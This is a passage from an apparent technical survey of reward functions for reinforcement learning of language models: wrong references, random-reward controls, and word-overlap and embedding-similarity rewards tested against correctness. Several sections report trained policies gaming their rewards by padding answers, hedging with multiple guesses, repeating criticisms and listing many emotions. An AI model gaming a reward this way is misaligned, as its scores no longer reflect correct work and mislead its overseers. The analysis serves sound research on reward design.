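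Calculating *J* separately for each question explains much of the difference. If the reference is wrong, a verifier that applies it faithfully rejects every correct answer, so *b* is 1 and *J* equals −*a*, where *a* is the share of wrong answers that match the reference. If few rollouts match it, the question contributes little. If the reference is a mistake the policy already tends to make, *a* is large and training reinforces the mistake. The wrong references came from the model's own errors, and during training the model received an average reward 149% higher with these references than with the correct ones.

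Repetition also matters, because a wrong reference pushes training toward the same wrong answer every time a question comes up, while random flips can fall differently each time. Correcting the rewards for a known average error rate does not solve this problem. Zhu and Kang gave one such method the true error rate, and it still did not consistently outperform ordinary GRPO.

At low error rates, the papers' findings differ less than their titles do, since a loss of 1.5 points at 10% noise would fall within the uncertainty of the programming experiments. But error rates in real datasets can be far higher. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and had to correct 62% of them. Five models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher when trained on the corrected examples than on the originals. Even a perfect comparison of meaning would not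 have prevented this loss, because the errors were in the examples themselves.

### Gains from random rewards

A model should learn nothing from a reward assigned by coin toss, which has a *J* of zero. Yet Gupta and Joshi report that in a 2025 study, random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, while correct rewards improved it by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards.

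One proposed explanation is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) extends this idea, hypothesizing that uninformative rewards make the model retrieve memorized answers. Another explanation is that clipping, which limits how far one GRPO update can change the policy, may strengthen habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are.

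Memorization by Qwen models cannot fully explain why uninformative rewards help. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that such rewards also helped a Llama model, though only on two types of task. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), an OLMo-2 model received coin-toss rewards for its responses to strings of random tokens. Its accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the strings came with a standard instruction to solve a math problem. The result was very different without the instruction. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The instruction apparently drew out useful behavior that some of the random updates then reinforced.

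An experiment on any new reward therefore needs a control run with random rewards, and preferably another that rewards only the format. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points on MATH-500 when trained with correct rewards, but only 7.7 of those points can be attributed to the information in the rewards, because training with random rewards produced the rest. Gupta and Joshi also recommend testing more than one model family and using benchmarks published after the model's training data was collected.

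## Does credit for shared words and characters track correctness?

Exact matching gives an answer with one unexpected word the same score as an answer with no content. Overlap measures score how much text a response shares with the reference answer, which gives a soft reward that can take any value between 0 and 1. They need no neural network and almost no computation, but they help only if answers that share more text with the reference also tend to be more correct.

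### How the measures count

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Dividing it by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity. In the balloon example, wrong answer B has "more" where the reference has "less", a difference of four substitutions. Both texts are 101 characters long, so the similarity is 1 − 4/101, or about 0.96.

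Python's `SequenceMatcher` finds the longest run of characters that two texts share, then repeats the search on the text to the left and right of that run. The score is 2*M*/*T*, where *M* is the number of characters in the matching runs and *T* is the total number in both texts. Answer B scores 0.97.

Other measures count words. Jaccard overlap is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts, divided by the number that appear in either. Token F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the response's words that are in the reference, and recall, the share of the reference's words that are in the response. *ZeroSearch* (2025), a method for training models to use search engines, writes it in word counts:

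$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times IN}{PN + RN}$$

Here *IN* is the number of shared words, *PN* is the number of words in the response and *RN* is the number in the reference. ROUGE-L replaces *IN* with the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them.

BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts runs of one to four adjacent words. If *pₙ* is the share of the response's *n*-word runs that also occur in the reference, the usual version is

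$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

The brevity penalty *BP* is 1 if the response is longer than the reference. Otherwise it is exp(1 − *r*/*c*), where *c* is the length of the response and *r* is the length of the reference. Without this penalty, a policy could earn a perfect score by outputting only a short phrase that is likely to appear in the reference.

The token F1 scores here ignore articles and punctuation. Counted this way, the balloon reference has 15 words. Answer B also has 15 and shares 14 of them, so its F1 is 28/30, or 0.93. The correct paraphrase, A, has 12 words and shares only "air", "than", "force", "is" and "upward", so its F1 is 10/27, or 0.37. "Balloon" does not match "balloon's". The table gives the scores of all four answers.

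| Measure | A (correct paraphrase) | B (wrong) | C (incomplete) | D (empty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Token F1 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L (F1) | 0.22 | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0 |
| BLEU | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

Every measure ranks B, the wrong answer, first, so any threshold low enough to accept A also accepts B. The word that makes B wrong has the same weight as any other word, one fifteenth of the text. BLEU gives A a score of zero because A shares no run of three words with the reference. With token F1 as the reward, GRPO would assign advantages of −0.03, +1.60, −0.46 and −1.11. This would strongly reinforce the wrong explanation and have almost no effect on the right one.

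F1 also falls when a correct answer includes extra words. In an example from *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026), the answer "Sweden" gets an F1 of 1.00 and "The country is Sweden" gets 0.40. In the same study, changing only the prompt that asked the model for an answer made average F1 on a set of questions about long conversations range from 18.7% to 52.9%.

### Short names and long sentences

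Overlap tracks correctness better when the answer is a name. On the text questions in *CUS-QA* (2025), a dataset about local knowledge, BLEU and ROUGE-L correlated above 0.85 with human judgments of correctness. The paper attributes this to the many named entities among the answers. But these correlations are between average scores for whole systems, and averaging can cancel out errors on individual answers, which are what GRPO compares.

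*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) compared short and long answers more directly. The researchers switched from a language model to a token F1 threshold for judging which of a model's answers meant the same thing. They measured how well the trained model's confidence separated its correct answers from its wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On HotpotQA, where answers are short names, the switch lowered this score by at most 0.019. On MS MARCO, where answers are full sentences, it lowered the score by 0.149 for a Qwen model and 0.131 for a Mistral model.

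*ListQA* (2026) found that, even for lists of facts, a language model agreed with human graders more often than a ROUGE threshold did. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* that F1 can give high scores to wrong answers that share many words with the reference. They got substantially better results when they replaced F1 with a language model's verdicts as the training reward.

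### Partial credit when exact matches are rare

A flawed soft reward can still be more useful than an accurate binary one that is almost always zero. If each rollout has a 1% chance of matching the reference exactly, a group of 16 contains no match 85% of the time, and then GRPO learns nothing from the question. An overlap score nearly always differs between rollouts, so GRPO still has a signal to learn from. In *LambdaPO*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that a binary reward gives the same score to reasoning that fails at the last step and to a complete fabrication, so they add the ROUGE-L score between the policy's reasoning and a reference solution to the reward.

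Software repair can test this argument because running the repaired program shows whether a fix works. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on bug reports from GitHub. The policy received a report and the relevant files and wrote a patch, a set of changes to the code. A malformed response earned −1, and any other response earned the `SequenceMatcher` score between its patch and the one the project's developers had accepted. Training took 1,600 steps, each with 32 problems and 16 rollouts per problem.

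The researchers also trained a version with the same setup but a reward of 1 for a patch identical to the developers' and 0 for any other well-formed patch. Its average reward was still about zero at the end of training. Both versions learned the required format about equally well, but the one trained on similarity repaired more bugs. The evaluation used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports with software tests that check whether the code works, not whether it resembles a reference. This is good evidence for partial credit on this task, though it rests on one training run per reward.

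Given the right files and a single attempt, the similarity-trained model fixed 34.8% of the bugs, compared with 29.6% for a model trained on worked examples and 5.4% for the original Llama. Much of the gap to the original Llama comes from formatting, because that model produced a well-formed patch only 12.2% of the time. The headline result of 41.0% required generating 500 candidate patches per bug and running tests to select one.

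Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage patches that work but look different from the reference. They chose similarity because running real projects was expensive and many had no environment to run in. Developers have since built such environments. According to *SWE-RM* (2025), recent coding agents, including Qwen3-Coder, GLM-4.5 and MiniMax-M1, learned from tests that fail before a correct repair and pass after it. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes such training with 64 rollouts per problem, in which the model edits a whole project and runs its tests. In *FC-SWE* (2026), the model follows a failed attempt with a second one from the original code, using the failed patch and the verifier's output as context.

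Tests accept any repair that works, but they make rewards sparse again. *SWE-RM* notes that tests cannot distinguish between two attempts that both fail, and that their results are only as reliable as the test suite. It therefore adds a model that scores attempts without running them.

### Three experiments with search agents

Most questions in factual research have no software tests, and overlap rewards remain common there. For example, *SIGHT* (February 2026) used token F1 as the reward for correct answers when training a search agent, a model that writes search queries, reads the results and then answers. Three experiments have compared F1 with exact matching for such agents, with conflicting results.

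*R1-Searcher* (2025) found that Qwen-2.5-7B-Base performed much better when trained with an F1 reward than with exact matching. The gap came mostly from two of the three test sets. On HotpotQA, the source of much of the training data, 65.4% of responses contained the reference answer after training with F1, compared with 62.0% after training with exact matching. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the shares were 63.6% with F1 and 29.0% with exact matching.

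Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, found that two Qwen2.5 models did worse when trained with F1 than with exact matching. During training with F1, the policy answered fewer and fewer questions, while the accuracy of the answers it did give stayed about the same. When the researchers subtracted 0.1 from the reward for not searching and another 0.1 for not answering, F1 overtook exact matching.

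They attribute the collapse to a missing answer earning the same zero as a wrong one. This explanation is incomplete, because exact matching also gives both a zero and did not collapse. They also did not try the penalties with exact matching, so their experiment shows that the penalties prevent the collapse with F1, but not that F1 is the better reward when both have the penalties.

Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues ran the most careful of the three comparisons, on the smallest model, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (September 2026). They trained Qwen3.5-0.8B with GRPO on MuSiQue, about 20,000 questions that each require two to four linked facts. One reward was exact matching, another was token F1, and a third was F1 with a format floor, which gave 0.1 to a well-formed answer that shared no words with the reference. They ran each reward with three random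 seeds, which set the question order and rollout sampling. They tested the trained models on 51,713 questions from seven datasets, six of which were not used in training.

| Experiment | Policy | Exact-match reward | Token F1 reward | F1 with floor or penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Searcher | Qwen-2.5-7B-Base | 39.7% | 60.6% | not tested |
| Xu, Lu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 42.2% | 39.1% | 42.9% |
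| Xu, Lu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 29.7% | 28.8% | 32.1% |
| Jayadas and colleagues | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 27.1% | 30.5% | 30.7% |

*R1-Searcher* counts responses that contain the reference answer, and the other two experiments count exact matches. The last row shows the average of each run's best result within 180 training steps. The untrained model scored 9.2%.

Exact matching came last with all three seeds, trailing plain F1 by 1.2, 1.9 and 6.9 points. If the three rewards were equally good, the chance of exact matching coming last every time would be 1 in 27, and the chance of any one of the three doing so would be 1 in 9. The researchers also used the test questions to pick each run's best checkpoint, which could produce gaps as small as the first two. In the only run that continued for a full pass through the data, exact matching recovered from 24.9% to 31.8%, passing F1 with the floor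 (30.9%) but not plain F1 (35.2%). A slow start may therefore explain part of its deficit.

Sparse rewards are a plausible cause. Early in training, fewer than 5% of rollouts matched the reference exactly, so at least 77% of groups of five would contain no match. But the researchers did not record how often this happened, and partial credit seems to have helped in a different way, by teaching the small model to finish. Under exact matching, it had less reason to learn this because a wrong answer gets no more reward than an unfinished one. On questions that need several facts, 22.8% of rollouts from the exact-match models ended without a usable answer, compared with 12.7% for F1 and 5.0% for F1 with the floor. Among rollouts that finished after two searches, the exact-match models were slightly more accurate than the others.

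The floor also makes training curves misleading, because it rewards well-formed wrong answers. In the longest run, F1 with the floor reached the highest reward of the three, 0.358, but its share of exact matches during training peaked at 20.5%, the lowest of the three.

### BLEU as a reward for following instructions

In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used BLEU as the reward on tasks that usually have no single correct answer. From a pool made up mostly of writing tasks, they selected 5,000 instructions on which the untrained model's responses had low BLEU scores, then trained three models on them with GRPO. For comparison, they trained the same models with a preference-based reward model. A language model graded the results on four benchmarks.

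| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| Imitation of the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

The random-reward runs rule out the explanation that any reward would have helped. Two of the researchers also compared 120 pairs of responses without knowing which model wrote which. One rated the BLEU-trained model's response at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other did so in 52.5%.

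BLEU, using five reference answers written by language models, also agreed with people's choice between two chatbot responses 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the reward model. Always picking the longer response agreed 65.1% of the time, which shows that much of this agreement is easy to get. A long response contains hundreds of word sequences that could match a reference, including names, figures and headings that a good response is likely to contain. Using more references also covers more acceptable wordings.

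These results concern preference more than correctness. BLEU did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, probably because equivalent expressions can look different. The 7B model trained with BLEU made more accurate factual claims than the other trained models on two of three question sets, but the factual accuracy metric checks the claims in a response, not whether they answer the question.

### More words, more reward

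A recall-based measure never falls when a response gets longer, so it rewards a policy for saying more. So does a verifier that checks only whether the response contains the reference answer. *R1-Searcher* tried such a verifier and got long responses with irrelevant information around the right answer. *ZeroSearch* reports the same behavior with a reward it calls exact match, but extra words cannot help under true exact matching, so its verifier presumably checked for containment. *ZeroSearch* switched to F1, which includes precision and therefore penalizes unmatched words.

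F1 still rewards hedging. Suppose a policy assigns a 50% probability to each of two answers, Sweden and Norway. Naming one of them gets an average F1 of 0.5, while "Sweden, Norway" gets 2/3 every time. In general, adding a word raises the expected score if its chance of matching exceeds half the current F1, so at an F1 of 0.4, any word with more than a 20% chance of matching helps. Under exact matching, the same hedge scores zero. In the experiment by Xu, Lu and colleagues, answers were about 18% longer with F1 than with exact matching during the first 250 steps, before the collapse.

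The same problem arises when the shared units are ideas. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained models to pick the better of two responses and explain why. Part of the reward depended on how well the model's criticisms matched a human's, with another language model identifying and comparing the points. A version of recall was the most accurate of the automatic scores they tried, and was right on 46 of 49 labeled examples. But when they trained with recall, the model wrote too many criticisms, and its benchmark results got worse as its reward rose.

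The researchers changed to F1 and gave the extra reward when it exceeded 0.5. Late in training, the model began to repeat identical criticisms, which could raise its score. For example, if a human made two points and the model makes one of them plus one irrelevant point, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. If the model states the matching point three times and the comparison counts each repetition, precision rises to 0.75 and F1 to 0.6, which is enough for the reward. The researchers then told the comparing model to check for repetition first. Token F1 and BLEU limit this effect because a word or phrase can count as a match at most as many times as it occurs in the reference.

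Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectGPT-RL*, tried penalties on length. Their model watches a video and lists the emotions it recognizes. The score ignores synonyms, so near-duplicates cost nothing and every further word is another chance of a match. The model learned to produce long lists. The researchers multiplied the reward by a penalty that applies when the number of predicted words *n* exceeds the number *m* in the reference:

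| Penalty | Value for *n* = 8, *m* = 4 | Score after training | Long lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 68.39 | yes |
| log *m* / log *n* | 0.67 | 68.05 | no |
| *m* / *n* | 0.50 | 67.79 | no |
| 1 / (*n* − *m* + 1) | 0.20 | 67.60 | no |

All three penalties stopped the long lists, though the strictest also lowered the reward during training. The small drop in the final score doesn't necessarily mean that the models got worse at recognizing emotions, because the benchmark uses the same kind of score that the long lists exploited. The penalties don't apply to answers of up to *m* words, so models can still guess within that limit. And if the reference contains a single word, log *m* is zero, so the most lenient formula in the table gives no reward to a two-word answer that includes the right word.

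## Does closeness between embeddings track correctness?

Overlap measures give the word "lighter" no credit when the reference answer has "less dense". Embeddings can give it credit because related texts have embeddings that lie close together. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that a neural network called an encoder assigns to a text. An encoder processes the whole text in one pass, so it needs far less compute than a language model that writes out a verdict. But closeness between embeddings is useful as a reward only if correct answers lie closer to the reference answer than wrong ones.

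### Comparing vectors

The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings *u* and *v* is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

An encoder learns from examples which texts should have similar embeddings. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapts an encoder to Tibetan by training it to place Chinese sentences close to their Tibetan translations and farther from the other sentences in each training batch. Translations make good pairs because they express the same meaning in different words. But the other sentences in a batch are usually about a different subject, so this kind of training rarely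 requires an encoder to separate a statement from its opposite.

BERTScore compares two texts token by token. The encoder assigns each token a vector that depends on the surrounding text. For each of the *n* tokens in the response, the program takes the highest cosine similarity with any of the *m* tokens in the reference. The average is the precision *P*, and the same calculation in the other direction gives the recall *R*:

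$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_i \cos(\hat{x}_j, x_i) \qquad R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_j \cos(x_i, \hat{x}_j) \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

BERTScore is in effect token F1 with partial credit for near matches. Researchers mostly use it to evaluate finished models, but some have used it for training. *Shaping Explanations* (Pappone, Lazzaroni et al., 2025) cites work on summarization in which a reward built on BERTScore embeddings outperformed ROUGE.

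### Related answers and correct answers

The wrong balloon answer, B, differs from the reference by one word, "more" instead of "less". A simplified encoder shows why this error is hard to detect. Suppose the encoder ignores articles and adds up one fixed vector for each remaining word. All the vectors have equal length, and those for different words are at right angles. The cosine similarity with the reference is then 18/19, or about 0.95, for B, compared with 0.46 for the correct paraphrase A, 0.40 for the incomplete answer C and 0 for the empty answer D.

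Some real word vectors point in similar directions instead of at right angles. That helps A, because "weighs" is related to "weight", but it also helps B, because "more" and "less" occur in similar sentences. Swapping two names would not change this simplified encoder's output, since the words stay the same. Real encoders can do better because they take word order and context into account, but the changed word is still only part of the text that the vector summarizes.

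BERTScore has a similar problem. If the words that B shares with the reference had the same vectors in both texts, B would score at least 0.93, its token F1, even if "more" resembled nothing in the reference. In practice, the changed word alters its neighbors' vectors, which may lower the score a little.

A puzzle in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (Benechehab, 2026) shows the same difficulty with numbers. The task is to combine 93, 78 and 46 to get 61, and the reference answer is 93 − (78 − 46). Leaving out the parentheses gives −31, while 46 + 93 − 78 is correct even though it looks less like the reference.

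Training results also show that reports can become closer to their references while agreeing with them less on facts. In *SDR*, Gulluk, Van Puyvelde and colleagues (2026) trained models to write chest X-ray reports with an embedding-based reward. On one dataset, this raised Qwen3-VL-2B's BERTScore, which measures similarity to the reference reports, from 0.339 to 0.367. It also lowered the model's RadGraph F1, which measures agreement on clinical findings, from 0.247 to 0.224. The experiment does not isolate negations or numbers.

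### Small gaps and full-strength updates

Similarity scores also tend to fall within a narrow range. Pappone and colleagues found that explanations of exam questions generally had high cosine similarity, whether or not they explained the same thing. Such texts share a language, a format and much of their vocabulary.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so it magnifies the small gaps that remain between rewards. Rewards of 0.71, 0.72, 0.73 and 0.74 have a standard deviation of 0.011, which gives advantages from −1.34 to +1.34. The table shows how several conversions of these four scores change the result.

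| Conversion | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71, 0.72, 0.73, 0.74 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| Fourth power | 0.25, 0.27, 0.28, 0.30 | −1.32, −0.47, +0.43, +1.36 |
| Threshold of 0.60, then rescale | 0.28, 0.30, 0.33, 0.35 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| Threshold of 0.72, then rescale | 0, 0, 0.04, 0.07 | −0.90, −0.90, +0.30, +1.51 |
| Three bins | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

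The threshold comes from Zhang and colleagues. Their reward is zero for a similarity *s* up to a threshold τ and rises linearly to 1 above it:

$$R_{\text{sim}} = \begin{cases} 0 & s \le \tau \\[4pt] \dfrac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau} & s > \tau \end{cases}$$

They set τ to the adequacy level the model had reached after briefly imitating references, so that training would concentrate on improvements beyond it. If every rollout in a group scores above τ, the formula shifts and scales all their rewards equally, which leaves the advantages unchanged. The threshold therefore matters only when some rollouts in a group fall below it.

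Rescaling does matter when developers add another reward. Zhang and colleagues also rewarded writing in a single language, because a multilingual encoder may give a high score to a mixture of Chinese and Tibetan. With τ = 0.6, rescaling makes differences in similarity 2.5 times as large relative to the language reward.

*Follow the Clues, Frame the Truth* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the scores into bins instead. A similarity of at least 0.7 earns 1, one from 0.5 up to 0.7 earns 0.5, and anything lower earns 0. In the example, all four rollouts land in the top bin, so the policy learns nothing from their differences, which is appropriate if those differences are noise. Near a cutoff, however, binning magnifies small differences. Scores of 0.69, 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72 become 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, and the lowest gets an advantage of −1.73 for being 0.01 below the cutoff. The cutoffs also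 have to suit the encoder. If nearly all texts on a subject score above 0.7, nearly every answer earns 1.

Without bins, an embedding reward almost never gives all the answers in a group the same score. Suppose a policy answers a question correctly 90% of the time. With an error-free binary verifier, all eight rollouts in a group are correct 43% of the time, and those groups leave the policy unchanged. With an embedding reward, the same groups cause a full-strength update toward whichever correct answers most resemble the reference. As the policy improves, a growing share of what it learns concerns wording. Dr. GRPO would keep the updates from these all-correct groups small.

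A separate correctness reward limits the problem when a group contains both right and wrong answers. If the first two rollouts in the example are correct and earn an extra point, the rewards are 1.71, 1.72, 0.73 and 0.74. The advantages are then +0.99, +1.01, −1.01 and −0.99, determined almost entirely by correctness. But if all four are correct, the extra point cancels out and the advantages again range from −1.34 to +1.34.

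### Similarity alongside a correctness reward

Pappone and colleagues used this combination to train a model for Italian medical-school entrance exams. The questions are multiple choice, and each comes with a tutor's written explanation. They started with an Italian version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and trained it further on textbooks, then on worked examples. They then ran GRPO for 1,000 steps with six rollouts per question. The reward was the sum of four parts: a point for the right answer, a point for correct formatting, a reward for including some reasoning, and the similarity between the model's explanation and the tutor's.

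To counter the bunching, they subtracted a baseline from the similarity and multiplied the result by 4:

$$R_{\text{sim}} = 4\,\big[\cos(v_{\text{gen}}, v_{\text{gt}}) - \cos(v_{\text{gen}}, v_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

Here *v*<sub>gen</sub> is the embedding of the model's explanation, *v*<sub>gt</sub> is the embedding of the tutor's explanation, and *v*<sub>ref</sub> is the average embedding of random texts from the dataset. This baseline differs between rollouts, so unlike a fixed threshold, it affects which of them score higher. An explanation that would fit any question lies close to the average and loses most of its reward. The factor of 4 affects only how much similarity counts relative to the other three parts of the reward.

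For comparison, the researchers replaced the embedding similarity with ROUGE-L or with scores from a language model. The choice of explanation reward made almost no difference to accuracy on questions in logic, mathematics and physics. Accuracy rose from 46.5% for the starting model to 58.1% with embeddings and 58.0% with either alternative.

The choice of reward affected which explanations other language models preferred. Three models compared anonymized pairs of explanations, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Training with embeddings gave a rating of 1554, compared with 1507 for ROUGE-L, 1481 for the language model's scores and 1467 for the starting model. Combining embeddings and ROUGE-L gave 1542. On the usual Elo scale, the lead of embeddings over ROUGE-L corresponds to winning about 57% of comparisons. These ratings measure preference,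 and no human checked whether the preferred explanations were more accurate.

Liu and colleagues provide evidence that rewarding similarity in intermediate steps can improve correctness. Their model takes a short video, describes clues from faces, voices and speech, and then names the emotions. The embedding reward scores each described clue by its similarity to the closest human-annotated clue, bins the scores and averages them. A separate reward grades the named emotions and has twice the weight.

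Training with all the rewards produced an average F1 of 43.0 on the final emotions, computed without embeddings. F1 fell to 39.3 without the embedding reward and to 38.4 without the reward for correct emotions. The embedding reward alone produced 37.9, compared with 36.8 from rewarding only the format. The published results don't include the spread across training runs, so differences of about a point may be chance. The 3.7-point drop without the embedding reward suggests that similarity contributed useful information about the clues, which the reward on final answers could not supply directly. The experiment did not compare binned scores with raw ones.

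### Similarity in place of a correctness reward

The most ambitious claim comes from a workshop paper by Benechehab, El Hili and colleagues (2026), *Embedding distance as a reward signal can replace verifiers for LLM reasoning*. They report that rewards based on distance matched the performance of training with the true reward on a reasoning task. Benechehab's doctoral thesis describes the method in detail. For a response ŷ, a reference *y* and an encoder *e*, the reward is

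$$r(\hat{y}, y) = -\,\big(e(\hat{y}) - e(y)\big)^{\!\top}\, U\,\big(e(\hat{y}) - e(y)\big)$$

The matrix *U* determines how much a difference in each direction counts. If *U* is the identity matrix, the reward is the negative squared distance. For vectors of length 1, the reward equals 2 cos − 2, and GRPO cancels both constants, so the policy learns what it would learn from cosine similarity.

To find a better *U*, Benechehab looked for the reward that would lead the trained policy to assign the highest probability to the reference answers. If both the policy's outputs and the references follow normal distributions, the solution is

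$$U^* = \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Sigma^{-1}$$

where λ is the strength of a bonus for varied outputs and Σ is the covariance of the references for a given question. Differences count less in directions where acceptable answers vary widely. In practice there is only one reference per question, so the method estimates Σ from the references to all questions. This changes its meaning. References differ between questions partly because the correct answers differ, and the estimated matrix discounts those directions too.

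Four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters trained for 400 steps on the number puzzles described above, with the embedding reward in place of a true check of the equation. On 10,000 new puzzles, their accuracy was comparable at every size to that of models trained with the true check, both with the weighted distance and with the identity matrix. The method's success on this task therefore did not depend on the weighting.

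This result is surprising because right and wrong equations can differ so little. The length of the text may explain part of it, since one symbol is a sizable share of a short equation. With the smallest model, results were much better when the reward compared only final answers than when it compared whole responses, including the reasoning. MiniLM, a small encoder, did worse than EmbeddingGemma and RoBERTa. The comparison lacks a control run with random rewards. The practical benefit is limited here, because a few lines of code can check these equations perfectly.

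*Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (Plashchinsky, 2025) also used no correctness reward, but tested much weaker models. It trained GPT-2 models on five short tasks, such as naming the opposite of an adjective, using references written by GPT-4o mini. The reward was the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the output and the reference, with negative values set to zero, raised to a power α of at least 1. A comparison run used a binary reward of 1 for a correct output and 0 otherwise. After 100,000 rollouts, the similarity reward had risen on all five tasks, while the binary reward was still near zero on each.

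That is good evidence that graded scores provide a signal where correct answers are too rare to learn from, but weak evidence that the models learned the tasks, because each curve shows the reward used in training and not accuracy. In one task, the model had to copy a text exactly. A perfect copy has a similarity of 1 and earns a reward of 1 at any α, but the average reward reached only 0.6 to 0.8, so some copies were still wrong. In another, the model had to turn a positive sentence into a negative one. The reward leveled off at about 0.4 while the outputs became almost deterministic. Plashchinsky warns that generic responses can score well under this reward, and a sentence on the right subject with the wrong sentiment might too.

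Long reports are a more natural use. Gulluk and colleagues split each X-ray report into sentences and embed each one separately, because the order of findings carries no diagnostic meaning. One of their measures, the Chamfer distance, applies the idea of BERTScore to sentences. For *n* sentence embeddings ê from the model's report and *m* embeddings *e* from the radiologist's, it is

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\hat{e}}\min_{e} d(\hat{e}, e) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{e}\min_{\hat{e}} d(\hat{e}, e)\right), \qquad d(\hat{e}, e) = \frac{1 - \cos(\hat{e}, e)}{2}$$

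The reward is 1 − *D*. The first term penalizes sentences with no counterpart in the reference, and the second penalizes omissions. Because the first term is an average, repeating a matching sentence in different words would lower it, much as repeated criticisms raised precision in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. The alternative, the Hausdorff distance, uses only the worst-matched sentence in either report. Gulluk and colleagues suggest that it penalizes contradictory findings, but it can do so only if the encoder places "no pneumothorax" far from "pneumothorax".

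They trained three models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on two datasets, ReXGradient and MIMIC-CXR, first by imitation and then with GRPO. They combined the embedding rewards with a format reward but used no correctness reward. The table shows the three models' average F1 on two clinical measures. One of these, CheXbert, checks whether two reports agree on a fixed list of conditions.

| Training | RadGraph, ReXGradient | RadGraph, MIMIC-CXR | CheXbert, MIMIC-CXR |
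|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.234 | 0.202 | 0.495 |
| Format reward | 0.239 | 0.203 | 0.500 |
| Format and exact match | 0.247 | 0.172 | 0.473 |
| Format and Chamfer | 0.254 | 0.218 | 0.498 |
| Format and Hausdorff | 0.247 | 0.219 | 0.515 |

On average, the embedding rewards improved agreement on findings more than the format reward did, except that Chamfer made no difference on CheXbert. The gains were modest. Exact matching did as well as Hausdorff on ReXGradient, but it made the models worse on MIMIC-CXR.

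Another experiment in the same paper suggests that part of this closeness has little to do with the individual patient. The researchers had four commercial models write several reports per X-ray and selected the one closest to the reports in the training data, which describe other patients. The selection did not use the X-ray or its reference report. Selecting by Chamfer distance raised average CheXbert F1 from 0.637 for a random choice to 0.676, and RadGraph F1 from 0.087 to 0.106. A report that resembles a typical one is apparently more likely to be right, perhaps because many patients share the same normal findings. For a patient with a rare condition, this method could favor the wrong report.

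Translation and headline writing also allow many wordings. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on both tasks in Tibetan, with the similarity and single-language rewards but no correctness reward. When language models judged the headlines, its win rate was 16.1% higher than that of a model trained by imitation, although its headlines shared fewer word sequences with the references. After training on translation, it scored 5.15 points higher than the imitation-trained model on a Chinese reading test, so it had lost less of its earlier ability. This smaller loss may be due as much to reinforcement learning, which limits how far each update changes the model, as to the embeddings.

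### Which tasks suit an embedding reward

Embedding similarity suits long answers that can be worded in many ways and whose mistakes usually change the subject or omit whole points. Explanations, translations and reports fit this description better than short factual answers, which a single number, name or "not" can make right or wrong. If part of the answer is easy to check, as in the medical exam, a rule can grade that part and similarity can grade the rest.

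Developers can test an encoder on their own task before training. Zhang and colleagues checked theirs on a small set of sentence pairs with different degrees of equivalence and found that the scores followed the intended order. For a stricter test, developers could write a correct paraphrase of each reference answer and a wrong version with one word changed, then count how often the paraphrase scores higher. If the paraphrase does not score higher than the wrong version, no threshold or rescaling can fix the reward, because neither ever reverses the order of two scores.

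## Can an entailment model tell whether two answers say the same thing?

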